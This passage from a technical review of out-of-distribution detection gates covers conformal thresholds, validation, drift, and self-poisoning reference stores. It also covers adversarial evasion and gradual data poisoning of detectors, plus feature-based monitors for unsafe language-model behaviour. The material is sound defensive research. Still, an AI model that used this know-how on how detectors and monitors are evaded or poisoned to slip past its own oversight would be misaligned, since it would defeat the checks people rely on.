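An operator who fixes the limit in advance needs only the middle row. The last row allows an operator to compare several limits on the same calibration data before choosing one. It uses the simplest of several adjustments that Bates and colleagues offer, which carries a penalty that persists however large the calibration set is. Another of their adjustments, based on simulation, carries a very small penalty when a gate tests single inputs against a large calibration set.

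### False discoveries in a batch

Suppose 10,000 films arrive in a day, 50 of them knee films, and the gate flags 45 of those. With false alarms limited to 1% of valid films, it also flags about 100 valid films, so 69% of its flags are false alarms. For a radiologist who reviews the flagged films, this share matters more than the false alarm rate among valid films. The expected value of this share is the false discovery rate.

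The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps that rate below a chosen level α for a batch of m inputs.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at most rα/m.
3. Flag the r inputs with the smallest p-values.

With a limit of rα/m, at most about rα valid inputs should be flagged, which is a share α of the r flags.

Suppose that α = 10% and that 45 of the knees score above every calibration film, while the other five look like chest films. With 9,999 calibration films, the procedure flags about 49 films, of which about four are valid. With 999, it will usually flag nothing, because the smallest possible p-value is then 0.001. That p-value passes step 2 only if at least 100 films share it, and only the 45 knees and about ten valid films score that high. The procedure also has to wait for the whole batch, so it suits an end-of-day review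 better than a gate that must release each film immediately.

All the p-values in a batch share one calibration set. If that set's scores happen to be low, every p-value in the batch is too small. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure's guarantee still holds under this dependence, on average over calibration sets.

Song, Jin and Candès (2026) point out in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* that the actual share of false discoveries in one batch can be much higher than the expected share. The guarantee on the expected share also fails if a user tries α = 5%, finds too few flags and switches to 10%. The paper instead gives an upper bound on the actual share that holds at every threshold simultaneously, with a probability such as 90%. The bound can be calculated by simulation because the joint distribution of valid p-values depends only on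 ranks, so it is the same for any data and any score.

Sharing a calibration set invalidates Fisher's combined test, which checks whether a batch contains any foreign input. The test adds up −2 ln p over the batch and compares the total with the value expected from independent p-values. The terms for two valid inputs have a correlation of only 1/(n + 2), but a large batch contains many pairs, and their correlations all add to the variance of the total. With three test inputs for every calibration input, the variance is about four times its value under independence, so the standard deviation is twice as large. A limit set 1.645 standard deviations above the mean for a 5% false alarm rate is then only 0.82 standard deviations above it, and the false alarm rate rises to 20.5%.

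The result is much worse with an unlucky calibration set. Bates and colleagues calculate that the false-alarm rate is at least 71.7% in the worst tenth of cases, and they provide a corrected version of the test. The problem is negligible when the batch is small relative to the calibration set. Testing 100 films against 10,000, for example, would raise the 5% false-alarm rate only to about 5.1%.

### Why valid data can't bound the miss rate

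No similar ranking argument exists for misses, because there are no scores from out-of-distribution inputs to rank. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that the difficulty is not limited to any particular method.

They consider situations that each combine a distribution of valid inputs, a distribution of foreign inputs and a share of foreign inputs in the mix. The designer has a family of possible detectors, such as all the settings of one neural network. Detection is learnable for a set of situations if some training method, given only valid data, gets ever closer to the best detector in the family as the data grow, at a guaranteed pace that is the same for every situation in the set.

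If the set contains every possible situation, detection is not learnable for any family in which at least two detectors disagree about what to flag, because in some situations valid and foreign inputs overlap. Suppose each input is described by one measurement, with valid values spread evenly from 0 to 1 and foreign values spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5. The table gives the share of all inputs each detector gets wrong.

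| Share of foreign inputs | Flag above 1 | Flag above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 45% |
| 90% | 45% | 5% |

The best possible error is 5% in both rows. But the valid data are identical in both, so a method that uses only valid data must return the same detector for both. Any single detector's errors on the two rows add up to at least 50%.

This might seem an unfair demand, since values between 0.5 and 1 really could be either kind. Fang and colleagues therefore also studied situations where valid and foreign inputs never overlap. Detection is still not learnable if the family of detectors meets three conditions:

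- For every possible input, some detector in the family flags it.
- The family has a finite VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that its detectors can divide into passed and flagged in every possible way, so it measures how flexible the family is.
- There is no upper limit on how many different inputs a detector in the family can pass.

Common neural networks meet these conditions when the number of possible inputs is infinite. A finite VC dimension normally guarantees that a model can learn ordinary classification, where training includes examples of every class. It doesn't guarantee this for out-of-distribution detection, because the designer has no foreign examples.

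A finite sample always leaves gaps, and the missing examples might lie in them. If films came in a million varieties, half valid and half foreign, with no pattern separating the two, a hospital that had collected 1,000 valid films still couldn't tell which of the remaining varieties were valid. If it passed them all, it would miss nearly every foreign film, and if it flagged them all, it would raise a false alarm on nearly every valid one.

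*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the extended version of the work, proves similar results for AUROC. Judging a detector by how it ranks inputs instead of by its decisions therefore doesn't remove the obstacle.

There are exceptions. For fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Stored images meet this condition, but even for small CIFAR-10 pictures the number of possible images has about 7,400 digits, so this exception is little help in practice. Detection can also be learnable when the valid distribution comes from a finite list, but only if, for each distribution on the list, a single detector comes close to the family's best on both valid inputs and every kind of foreign input that might accompany them. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect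 one algorithm to work everywhere.

### Assumptions that make detection learnable

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, examined which assumptions are enough to make OOD detection learnable. They also relaxed the definition of learnable so that a method must eventually reach the desired accuracy in every situation, but nobody has to be able to state in advance how many samples it will need.

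| Assumption about valid and foreign inputs | Learnable eventually? | With a sample size known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | no | no |
| A gap wider than τ between them | yes | yes, if the valid region has a limited width |
| No overlap, and a smooth density for either group | yes | yes, if the valid region has a limited width |
| No overlap, and a convex valid region in two or more dimensions | no | no |
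| The same, and valid inputs that have a density | yes | no |

A density is "smooth" here if it can't change faster than a known limit. The result in the first row is stronger than that of Fang and colleagues because it holds even under the relaxed definition and with no restriction on the family of detectors.

Garov and Chaudhuri's basic method passes an input only if no permitted situation consistent with the valid samples would make it foreign. If a gap of τ separates valid inputs from foreign ones, the gate passes every input within a distance τ of some valid sample and flags the rest. This is the nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1. Under that assumption, it never passes a foreign input, and it flags fewer valid inputs as the samples fill the valid region.

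But the designer has to know τ, which can't be estimated from valid data. If a hospital assumes a gap of 2 and abdominal films are only 1 away from its chest films, the gate will pass them, and checking the gate on the calibration set won't reveal the mistake. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks happen to have helpful properties like these. That is plausible, but a hospital has to test its own gate on foreign films to find out whether it applies there.

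### How many foreign inputs a test needs

If a gate misses a share q of some kind of foreign input, it catches all of 300 independent examples with probability (1 − q)³⁰⁰, which is 0.049 for q = 1%. A gate with a miss rate of 1% or more would therefore catch all 300 less than 5% of the time, so a test with no misses supports a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence. In general, if a gate misses none of n independent examples, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/n.

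Even a single miss raises the number of trials required.

| Misses in the test | Trials needed to show a miss rate below 1% | Trials needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,300 |

A tester has to fix the number of films before the test starts, because adding more after a miss until the result looks good enough would invalidate the confidence level.

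The trials must also be independent. If each patient's films look alike, 300 knee films from ten patients are closer to ten trials than to 300. Ten trials without a miss only show that the miss rate is below 26%.

The bound covers only the kind of input in the test. ODIN's miss rate at a single threshold varied widely between foreign sets, so a result for knees is little evidence about abdomens. Mixing kinds in one test can hide how weak the evidence is for one of them. If a test contains 290 holiday photographs and ten abdominal films, and the detector misses none, the bound is 1% for that mixture but 26% for abdominal films. A hospital that wants a 1% bound for each of ten kinds needs about 300 films of each. To be 95% confident that all ten bounds hold together, it needs 528 of each.

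### A validation protocol

A hospital can test both claims with the following protocol.

1. Divide the valid films into training, calibration and test sets. Keep all films from one patient in the same set, and take the test films from a later period if possible, since that is closer to how the gate will work in use.
2. List the kinds of foreign input that might arrive, and divide the list itself. For example, the developers might use knees and scanned letters to compare detectors while someone else holds back hands, abdomens and ultrasound images.
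3. Choose the detector and all its settings using the training films and the development kinds.
4. Set the threshold from the calibration films, record it and freeze it along with everything else that affects the score, including how the software resizes images.
5. Run the test films and the held-back kinds through the gate once.
6. Report the number of errors and trials for each kind of foreign input and each subgroup of valid inputs, with confidence intervals.

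The valid test films are necessary even with a conformal threshold, because the guarantee holds only if the data are exchangeable, and the test can show that they aren't. If the gate flags 5% of 3,000 test films instead of the expected 1%, bad luck with the calibration set is a very unlikely explanation. The films have probably changed, or some of the calibration data got into the training set.

Results by subgroup are necessary because the conformal guarantee is an average over all valid films. The numbers below are invented.

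| Valid test films | Films | False alarms | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients without implants | 2,900 | 20 | 0.7% | 0.4% to 1.1% |
| Patients with implants | 100 | 10 | 10% | 4.9% to 17.6% |
| All | 3,000 | 30 | 1.0% | 0.7% to 1.4% |

The gate meets its overall target exactly but withholds the automatic decision from one in ten patients with implants. The hospital could calibrate a separate threshold for patients with implants, and the same proof would then apply to them as a group. The hospital would need at least 99 calibration films with implants, and many more for a precise rate. Lowering the false-alarm rate for this group would also make the gate miss more of the foreign films that the hospital records as belonging to the group.

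Holding back whole kinds of input for testing gives some indication of how the gate handles inputs that nobody foresaw. If the hospital held back individual films instead, the developers would already have tuned the detector on other knee films, and the test would only measure how well it recognises more of them.

Even so, testing only five held-back kinds limits what the hospital can conclude. If the gate handled all five well, and they were a random sample of the kinds that could arrive, the hospital could conclude at 95% confidence only that the gate fails on fewer than 45% of kinds. Testing thousands of films of each kind would not improve that figure. The five also aren't a random sample, because they include only kinds that someone thought of.

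### Tuning on the test outliers

Skipping the division in step 2 makes the results look better than they are, partly through luck. Suppose developers try 20 versions of a detector on 100 foreign films, and each version has a true miss rate of 20%. If their errors are independent, the lowest measured miss rate will be about 12% or 13%, and the developers will report that number. Similar versions tend to make the same errors, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

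A larger test set fixes the problem of luck, but a detector can still become specialised to the kind of images in that set. Developers who tune on knee films will favour settings that happen to detect knees, and those settings may be worse for other films. The feature directions that Li and colleagues selected with one foreign set had this weakness. They made that selection as a deliberate experiment, but a developer who keeps adjusting a detector until its benchmark score improves is also fitting it to one set, only more slowly.

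The threshold is just as easy to tune on the test set by accident. FPR@95 sets the threshold from valid inputs, which is sound if those inputs are calibration films. If a tester computes the 95% point on the valid test films instead, the reported false-alarm rate will be 5% by construction, and the test can't show that the threshold fails on new data. Choosing the threshold with the fewest total errors on the test set is worse, because it uses both the valid and the foreign test inputs and depends on their proportions. If half the test films are foreign, this method would give a much lower threshold than suits a hospital where one film in 200 is foreign.

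### AUROC and fixed thresholds

AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%, and few operators would accept anything but a low rate. Chen and colleagues report both AUROC and the share of unsafe cases caught at a 5% false-alarm rate. On the language model LLaMA3-8B, their detector based on frequently active features had an AUROC of 0.937 but caught only 45.7% of unsafe cases at that rate. The two measures can also rank detectors differently, as they did on another model, Ministral-8B.

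| Detector | AUROC | Unsafe cases caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' frequent-feature detector | 0.914 | 67.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.892 | 45.8% |
| Mixture of normal distributions | 0.881 | 66.4% |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.829 | 69.4% |

On Ministral-8B, the support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the safe examples, has the lowest AUROC of the four detectors but catches the most. A developer who used AUROC to shortlist detectors for that model would probably have discarded it. On LLaMA3-8B, however, it catches only 18.5%.

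There is little recent evidence on how well fixed thresholds work under new shifts. Seo and colleagues calibrated a threshold only on familiar data, kept it fixed, and report that their filter effectively prevented failures in three robot tasks, in simulation and on hardware. This is encouraging for those tasks, but the filter also prevents familiar failures, so its success rate doesn't measure how many unfamiliar situations the threshold detects.

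Chen and colleagues tested a less favourable case, harmless text from new sources, and their detector flagged between 12% and 92% of it, depending on the language model. Adjusting the scores with a small labelled sample reduced this to at most 4.1%, but the operator of a real gate would first need to notice the new source and collect a labelled sample from it.

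## Updating the reference data under drift, contamination and attack

A threshold that a hospital validated in January may be wrong by June. Suppose the scores of valid films are normally distributed and the gate flags the top 1%. If a new scanner raises every score by half a standard deviation, the gate will flag 3.4% of valid films.

A frozen reference set becomes outdated as the hospital's films change. The hospital could add recent films, but nobody has labelled those, and some may be knee films that the gate missed. Including them would make later knee films score as more typical, so the gate may accept inputs it should stop.

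### Stale thresholds

Balachandran (2026) measured both failures in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*. This July 2026 preprint is by one independent researcher, who is the only person to have replicated the results so far.

Balachandran tested detectors in 96 settings, each combining a set of valid data, a set of foreign data and a model that computes their features. The models process images, text or scanned documents. For each setting, Balachandran simulated streams in which 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of the inputs were foreign, arriving either at random or in bursts. The detectors received no labels from the stream.

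Thresholds set on the training data and then frozen gave an average false alarm rate of 19.4%, against a target of 10%. Thresholds set on held-out valid data from the same source as the stream gave 10.0%. Correcting the features' averages closed none of this gap because their spread had changed. Correcting both average and spread closed about 75% of it when the correction was estimated from known valid inputs, but only about 38% when it was estimated from the stream.

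Some of the excess may come from calibrating on training data, which Balachandran argues is the only data a deployed system has. A hospital with a separate calibration set should start closer to its target. The experiment also compares two fixed collections of data, so it doesn't show how quickly a threshold becomes outdated.

### How a detector poisons its own store

Some detectors add incoming inputs to their stored examples to account for drift. One type keeps a store of foreign examples and adds the most foreign-looking inputs from each batch. An input scores high if it resembles this store more than it resembles the valid reference data. Another type adds the most ordinary-looking inputs to its store of valid examples.

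In bursty streams with at most 10% foreign inputs, more than 90% of the examples stored as "foreign" by the end were actually valid. The detectors using these stores lost an average of 0.163 AUROC compared with their frozen versions. The abstract gives 0.163 as the maximum loss, but the loss in the worst setting was 0.41. In a replication with new random streams from the same 96 settings, the average loss was 0.114. Detectors that added to a store of valid examples lost much less, 0.026 in the first run and 0.028 in the replication.

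For a hospital, the failure would develop like this:

1. A batch arrives with no foreign films. The rule adds a fixed share of each batch, so it stores the highest-scoring valid films, perhaps those of patients with right-sided hearts.
2. Later films of such patients resemble the store, so their scores rise.
3. Their higher scores put them among the films that the rule adds next.
4. The store fills with valid films, and real knees no longer stand out.

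Balachandran describes the loop with a straight line. If a share ρ of the store is valid, then the valid share of the next additions is

q = a + bρ,

where a is the share of wrong additions when the store is clean, and b measures how strongly past mistakes cause new ones. With 10% foreign inputs in the stream, the fitted values were a = 0.17 and b = 0.77. Suppose the store starts with only foreign films, and each round replaces a random half of it with new additions.

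| Round | Valid share of the additions | Valid share of the store afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 9% |
| 2 | 24% | 16% |
| 3 | 29% | 23% |
| 10 | 55% | 52% |
| 20 | 68% | 67% |
| eventually | 74% | 74% |

The store's valid share, ρ, stops changing when it equals the valid share of the additions, which happens at ρ = a/(1 − b). Without the feedback, b would be 0 and ρ would settle at 17%.

The fitted values depend heavily on how many foreign inputs the stream contains.

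| Foreign share of the stream | a | b | Valid share of the store, eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

When only 1% of inputs are foreign, feedback has little effect. The rule has to add a fixed share of every batch, even though most batches contain nothing foreign to add, so the quota is the main cause of the failure in the streams most like a hospital's. In a test on 12 settings, raising the quota from 5% to 50% of each batch increased the average loss from 0.08 to 0.37.

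A self-updating memory can improve even when it starts out wrong. *Efficient Test-time Adaptation through Candidate Verification and Divergence Shifts* (2026) describes an image classifier that stores examples of each known class as it works. When the researchers filled its memory entirely with wrong examples, the share of correct examples rose to 66% with one network and 73% with another, so at least a quarter of the memory was still wrong. The system sorts images into known classes, so the result may not carry over to detecting images that belong to none of them.

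### A frozen reserve for checking additions

Balachandran's fix stops the store's contents from affecting what is added to it. The detector uses the original score to compare each candidate with a reserve, a fixed set of known valid inputs. It adds a candidate to the store only if the candidate's conformal p-value against the reserve is very small, about 0.006 or less at the settings used. There is no quota, so the detector may add nothing from a batch with no suspicious inputs.

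In a batch of 64 valid inputs, about 0.4 would pass this test by chance. Allowing for an unlucky reserve raises the limit to 0.62 per batch. Neither number depends on what the store already contains, so earlier mistakes can't make later ones more likely. In the main experiments, valid inputs never made up more than 11.1% of the store, and the false alarm rate averaged 5.6%, against a target of 10%.

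The repair does not improve detection. The repaired detector ranks inputs by the original score, so its AUROC is the same as the frozen detector's. It splits its false-alarm allowance between that score and a second check that uses the store, but the second check did not raise the median detection rate. A detector that used the whole allowance on the original score caught about 11 percentage points more of the foreign inputs. Adding thousands of known-valid inputs to a store of valid examples changed AUROC by less than 0.005. On this evidence, an operator could do without the store.

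The repair also depends on a current reserve. In the experiments, the reserve came from the same source as the valid inputs in the stream. If a hospital's reserve predated its new scanner, more valid films would pass the test for entry, so someone still has to collect and check recent films.

### Foreign inputs in the calibration set

A few foreign films may slip into the calibration set even when the hospital tries to keep it clean. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) shows that this usually makes a gate too lenient. Foreign films tend to have high scores, so they push the threshold up. The false alarm rate then falls below its target, but the gate misses more foreign films.

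The gate with 999 calibration films and a 1% limit flags a film if at most nine calibration films score at least as high. Suppose some of the 999 are knee films, and every knee film scores above every chest film.

| Knees among the 999 | False-alarm rate | New knees flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 100% |
| 20 | 0% | 48% |

In the last row, the gate flags a new knee only if its score is among the ten highest of 21 knees. It therefore misses about half of new knees, even though the score separates knees from chests perfectly.

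Deleting the highest-scoring calibration films without looking at them risks extra false alarms. If the set was clean, deleting the top 20 raises the false-alarm rate to about 3%. Bashari and colleagues instead have a person label the highest-scoring examples, perhaps 50, and remove only the foreign ones. In their experiments on real data, this recovered much of the lost detection without pushing false alarms above the target. The method assumes that foreign inputs tend to score high. An attacker who plants low-scoring inputs can instead lower the threshold and cause extra false alarms.

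Balachandran also proposes a way to set the threshold from a contaminated live stream without labels. If at most 5% of the stream is foreign and the target is 10% false alarms, the gate flags the top 9.5% of all inputs. Of 1,000 films, it flags 95, which is at most 10% of the 950 or more valid films even if every flagged film is valid. In 1,695 simulated runs with clear drift, this method (with an extra margin for sampling error) had a false alarm rate that averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%. It typically caught about 67% of the foreign inputs that an ideally placed threshold would have caught.

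The operator has to supply an upper limit on contamination or estimate one from the stream. The estimate is reliable only under an assumption about how drift and foreign inputs affect the scores, and unlabelled data can't confirm that assumption.

### Drift and contamination that look identical

Harmless drift and contamination can produce exactly the same stream. Balachandran proves this by constructing two situations, illustrated here with 1,000 films. The old threshold flagged the top 10% of valid films, and "the tail" means the films above that threshold.

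- In world A, all 1,000 films are valid, but the valid distribution has drifted. Now 145 films score in the tail.
- In world B, the valid distribution hasn't changed, but 50 films are foreign and have the same scores as films in the tail. The 950 valid films contribute 95 films to the tail and the foreign ones contribute 50, which again makes 145.

The scores have the same distribution in both cases, so any rule that uses only old valid data and the unlabelled stream must behave the same way in both.

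To keep false alarms at 10% in world A, the rule can flag at most 100 films. In world B, it therefore flags at most 100 of the 145 films in the tail. The foreign films are spread through the tail just as the valid ones are, so the rule catches at most 69% (100/145) of them.

The general formula follows from the same steps. Let α be the permitted false-alarm rate and π the foreign share in world B.

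1. The valid films in world B put a share α(1 − π) of the stream in the tail, and the foreign films add π. The tail therefore holds π + α(1 − π) of the stream.
2. All films in world A are valid, so the rule may flag at most a share α of the stream.
3. Foreign films make up the same proportion of the tail at every score, so the largest share of them that the rule can catch is

α / (π + α(1 − π)).

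With α = 0.10 and π = 0.05, this is 0.10/0.145 = 0.69. A stricter limit on false alarms lowers the ceiling considerably.

| Foreign share of the stream | Ceiling with 10% false alarms | Ceiling with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 96% | 67% |
| 1% | 92% | 50% |
| 5% | 69% | 17% |
| 10% | 53% | 9% |

Like the learnability theorem, this result concerns the worst case. If the 50 foreign films were knees that scored above every chest film, flagging the top 100 would catch all of them. The ceiling limits what a rule can guarantee when nobody knows what the foreign films look like. Balachandran notes that the measured 67% is close to the 69% ceiling, but that this doesn't prove the method is nearly optimal, because the foreign inputs in the tests were easier to recognise than those in world B.

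### Labels and outside information

A few labels can distinguish the two worlds. If a radiologist looks at ten random films from the tail, all ten will be valid in world A. In world B, where 50 of the 145 are foreign, the chance that all ten are valid is only about 1%. The hospital can then raise the threshold in world A or keep the old one in world B, where it catches all 50 foreign films and flags 10% of the valid ones. A mixture of drift and contamination would take more labels to measure.

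Labels from the tail are far more useful than labels from the whole stream. In world B, ten films drawn at random from all 1,000 would include no foreign film about 60% of the time.

Outside information can also help. If the tail grew on the day the hospital installed a new scanner, and only among films from that scanner, drift is the more likely explanation. A record of which body part the technician meant to X-ray could directly identify the knee films. A reliable upper limit on contamination raises the ceiling. With 10% false alarms, a limit of 1% foreign films raises it from 69% to 92%.

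### Inputs altered to look ordinary

The foreign inputs discussed so far were accidental. An attacker can also alter a foreign input so that the gate passes it, which security researchers call evasion, or alter valid inputs so that the gate flags them. Kloft and Laskov (2010) point out in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* that enough false alarms may lead an operator to switch the gate off.

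Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) report in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* that the best current detectors are highly susceptible to such changes. Some defences protect against one of the two kinds of attack but leave the detector open to the other. Their method, ROSS, adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the median of the scores. It also uses how much the scores vary, because they found that the scores of foreign inputs tend to be less stable under noise. ROSS beat earlier methods by up to 0.40 AUROC under attack, although more noise made it less accurate on unaltered inputs. The tests covered only particular attacks, so a different attack might still succeed.

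A certificate gives a stronger assurance. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) defines it for classifiers, a model is robust at an input if its decision stays the same for every permitted alteration of that input. Randomised smoothing is a common way to prove this. It runs the model on many noisy copies and takes the most common decision. *Position* (2025) gives the distance within which the decision can't change. For a gate with only two decisions, the formula simplifies to

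r = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a lower confidence bound on the share of noisy copies that get the winning decision, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share to a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.90, then r is 0.32. For a CIFAR-10 picture with pixel values between 0 and 1, an alteration of that size spread evenly over all 3,072 values would change each by about 1.5 of the usual 255 brightness levels.

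A certificate doesn't show that the gate's decision was right. If the gate wrongly passes an unaltered knee film, the certificate guarantees only that it will also pass slightly altered versions. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes to that film or other foreign images. *Position* argues more generally that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure.

Several papers adapt certificates to OOD detection. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) trains a classifier with provable guarantees for adversarially altered OOD images and reports almost no loss of accuracy on in-distribution images. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) joins a standard classifier to a separate, certified detector. Its design also stops confidence from growing far from the training data, which Hein and colleagues proved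 happens in ReLU networks. In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023), Franco, Korth and colleagues certify detection around an input for any network, without further training.

*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) reports that certified detectors still did worse than models trained on altered images in a common test that let each pixel value change by up to 8 of 255 levels. Those models had no proof of robustness, so an operator had to choose between better test results and a guarantee.

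### Gradual poisoning of the reference set

If a detector updates itself from live inputs, an attacker can also try to gradually shift which inputs it accepts as normal. Kloft and Laskov worked out how large this shift can be for a simple detector that flags any input more than a fixed distance from the average of its stored data.

If the attacker controls all the new inputs and the detector never discards old ones, i malicious inputs can move the average by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, where n is the initial number of stored inputs. Moving it by three radii takes about 19n inputs. But such a detector adapts very slowly to real change. If it stores only n inputs and replaces an old one each time a new one arrives, the same move takes 3n inputs, and there is no upper limit on the total shift.

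The attacker's position is much weaker with only a share ν of the incoming data. On average, each new input lets the attacker push the centre outwards by at most ν/n radii. If the centre is already D radii away from its starting point, the ordinary inputs pull it back by (1 − ν)D/n. The two balance at

D = ν / (1 − ν).

An attacker who controls 5% of the data can therefore shift the average by at most 0.053 radii in expectation, however long the attack lasts. With 50%, the limit is one radius.

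This derivation assumes that the detector accepts every ordinary input. If the average moves far enough, the detector will start rejecting some of these inputs, and the rest will pull the average back less strongly. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard that stops the updates and restores a safe earlier version if false alarms exceed a set rate. With false alarms capped at 0.5% and an attacker who controls 5% of the data, the limit on the expected shift rises only to 0.058 radii.

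They tested the theory on recorded web traffic with 20 kinds of malicious request. They calculated that the attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the request. For one request that required 15.2%, a simulated attack failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%. Controlling that much traffic would be difficult on a busy website but perhaps easy on a quiet one.

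The proof assumes that the average of the ordinary data stays fixed, so it excludes the drift that made updating necessary. When the ordinary data drift, the average can move further than the limit allows without any attack, and the operator can't tell from the shift alone whether an attack caused it.

Balachandran's frozen reserve provides a different guarantee, a limit on how many valid inputs enter the store by mistake. An attacker who controls the foreign inputs, but not the valid inputs or the reserve, can't raise this limit. The guarantee doesn't limit how many foreign inputs go undetected. In a test where foreign inputs increasingly resembled valid ones, false alarms stayed low and the store stayed clean, but the share of foreign inputs caught fell from 61.5% to 0.4%.

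Other recent certificates cover the training of models in general. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) bounds the effect of poisoned training data, including when an attacker can change a few examples by any amount. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) describes earlier certificates for neural networks as incomplete, meaning that they can fail to certify a safe model, and presents a complete method. Both methods need a stated limit on what the attacker can change. A hospital that adds unlabelled films to its reference set every day would first have to justify such a limit.

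## What happens after an input is flagged

When a gate withholds a decision, the case still needs an outcome. For example, a patient still needs a diagnosis, and a moving car still has to be controlled. How much a gate helps therefore depends on what the system can do instead and how often it has to do it.

### Responses to a flag

| Response | Hospital | Loan office | Moving vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
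| Refuse to decide | available | available, if the applicant isn't turned down as a result | not available on the road |
| Ask for a new input | find the right film or repeat the X-ray | ask for a clearer or missing document | the next camera frame, which often has the same fault |
| Use a simpler fallback | a fixed rule for which films are urgent | an older scorecard with fewer variables | a slower driving mode |
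| Defer to a person | a radiologist | a loan officer | only if a driver is ready |
| Move to a safe state | rarely relevant | rarely relevant | stop at the roadside |

Hodge and colleagues mention two responses for autonomous systems: asking a human operator to intervene and switching to a safe fallback with reduced performance. The choice often depends on how much time there is. A radiologist can read a flagged film an hour later, but a car at 90 km/h covers 125 metres in the five seconds a distracted driver might need to take over. If the car instead brakes gently, at 3 m/s², it needs 104 metres to stop and must keep steering until it does. It can do that safely only with a controller or sensor unaffected by the original problem.

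The fallback can also miss dangers. Hodge and colleagues describe FORTRESS, a system for mobile robots that uses large pretrained models to generate fallback plans and treats a plan as safe if it isn't close to a known failure. A new kind of failure may not resemble any known one, so this check has the same weakness as a gate tuned on known outliers. Running the detector also takes up some of the time available to respond. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report how long their detectors take to run, and even fewer consider the worst case.

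Asking for a new input works when the input itself is faulty, as with a blurred scan of a payslip, but allowing repeated attempts can weaken the gate. If a gate misses 60% of foreign documents and each new scan gives an independent result, an applicant who submits a foreign document up to three times has a 94% chance of getting it through. Real scans of one document would give similar scores, so the true figure would be lower, but a loan office still has reason to limit the number of attempts.

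Withholding an automated decision can also have the same effect as a rejection. If the loan office treats every flagged application as declined, it will deny loans to people with unusual incomes because the reference set contained few people like them.

### Chow's reject rule

When a person can take over, the system needs a rule for when to ask. The standard one is Chow's rule, from 1970. Suppose a wrong automatic decision costs 1, a review costs d, and a correct automatic decision costs nothing. If the model's label is right with probability p, then

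- acting costs 1 − p on average, and
- reviewing costs d.

If the model is right with probability p, and a review carries d times the loss of an error, then acting has a lower expected loss than review when 1 − p < d. The system should therefore act only when p > 1 − d. If the loss from a review is a tenth of the loss from an error, d is 0.1 and the model has to be more than 90% likely to be right.

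| Probability of being right | Average cost of acting | Cost of review | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.10 | act |
| 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.10 | act |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 | review |

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system only has to determine which side of the limit p is on, not its exact value. The cost of a review can also differ from case to case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). For example, a hospital could use a higher d at night, when only one radiologist is on duty, so that fewer films are sent to review.

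Two of the rule's simplifications matter in practice. It assumes that the reviewer is always right, but if the reviewer errs on 3% of cases, the cost of a review rises from 0.1 to 0.13 and the limit falls to 87%. The rule also gives every error the same cost. If missing a pneumonia costs 20 times as much as wrongly reporting one, labelling a film normal when it has a 5% chance of pneumonia costs 20 × 0.05 = 1 on average, ten times the cost of a review.

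### Chow's rule on foreign inputs

Chow assumed that the true probabilities were known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that they usually aren't, and cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which Chow's rule did poorly when the probability estimates were badly off. Fumera and colleagues proposed a separate threshold for each class, but separate thresholds can't correct the estimates for an input that belongs to no class.

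The knee X-ray with a softmax probability of 93.6% for pneumonia is such an input. Under Chow's rule with d = 0.1, the system acts on the prediction because 93.6% exceeds the 90% threshold, with an expected loss of 0.064. But none of the model's labels is right for a knee, so the true probability of a correct label is 0 and the true loss is 1, ten times the loss assigned to a review.

The repair is to include the probability q that the input is OOD. If every label on an OOD input counts as an error, the model is right with probability (1 − q)p, and the rule becomes

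act only if (1 − q)p > 1 − d.

For the knee, the system should now request a review once q exceeds 3.8%. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) develops a more general version, with separate losses for different outcomes, and shows that it reduces to the standard rule when no inputs are OOD.

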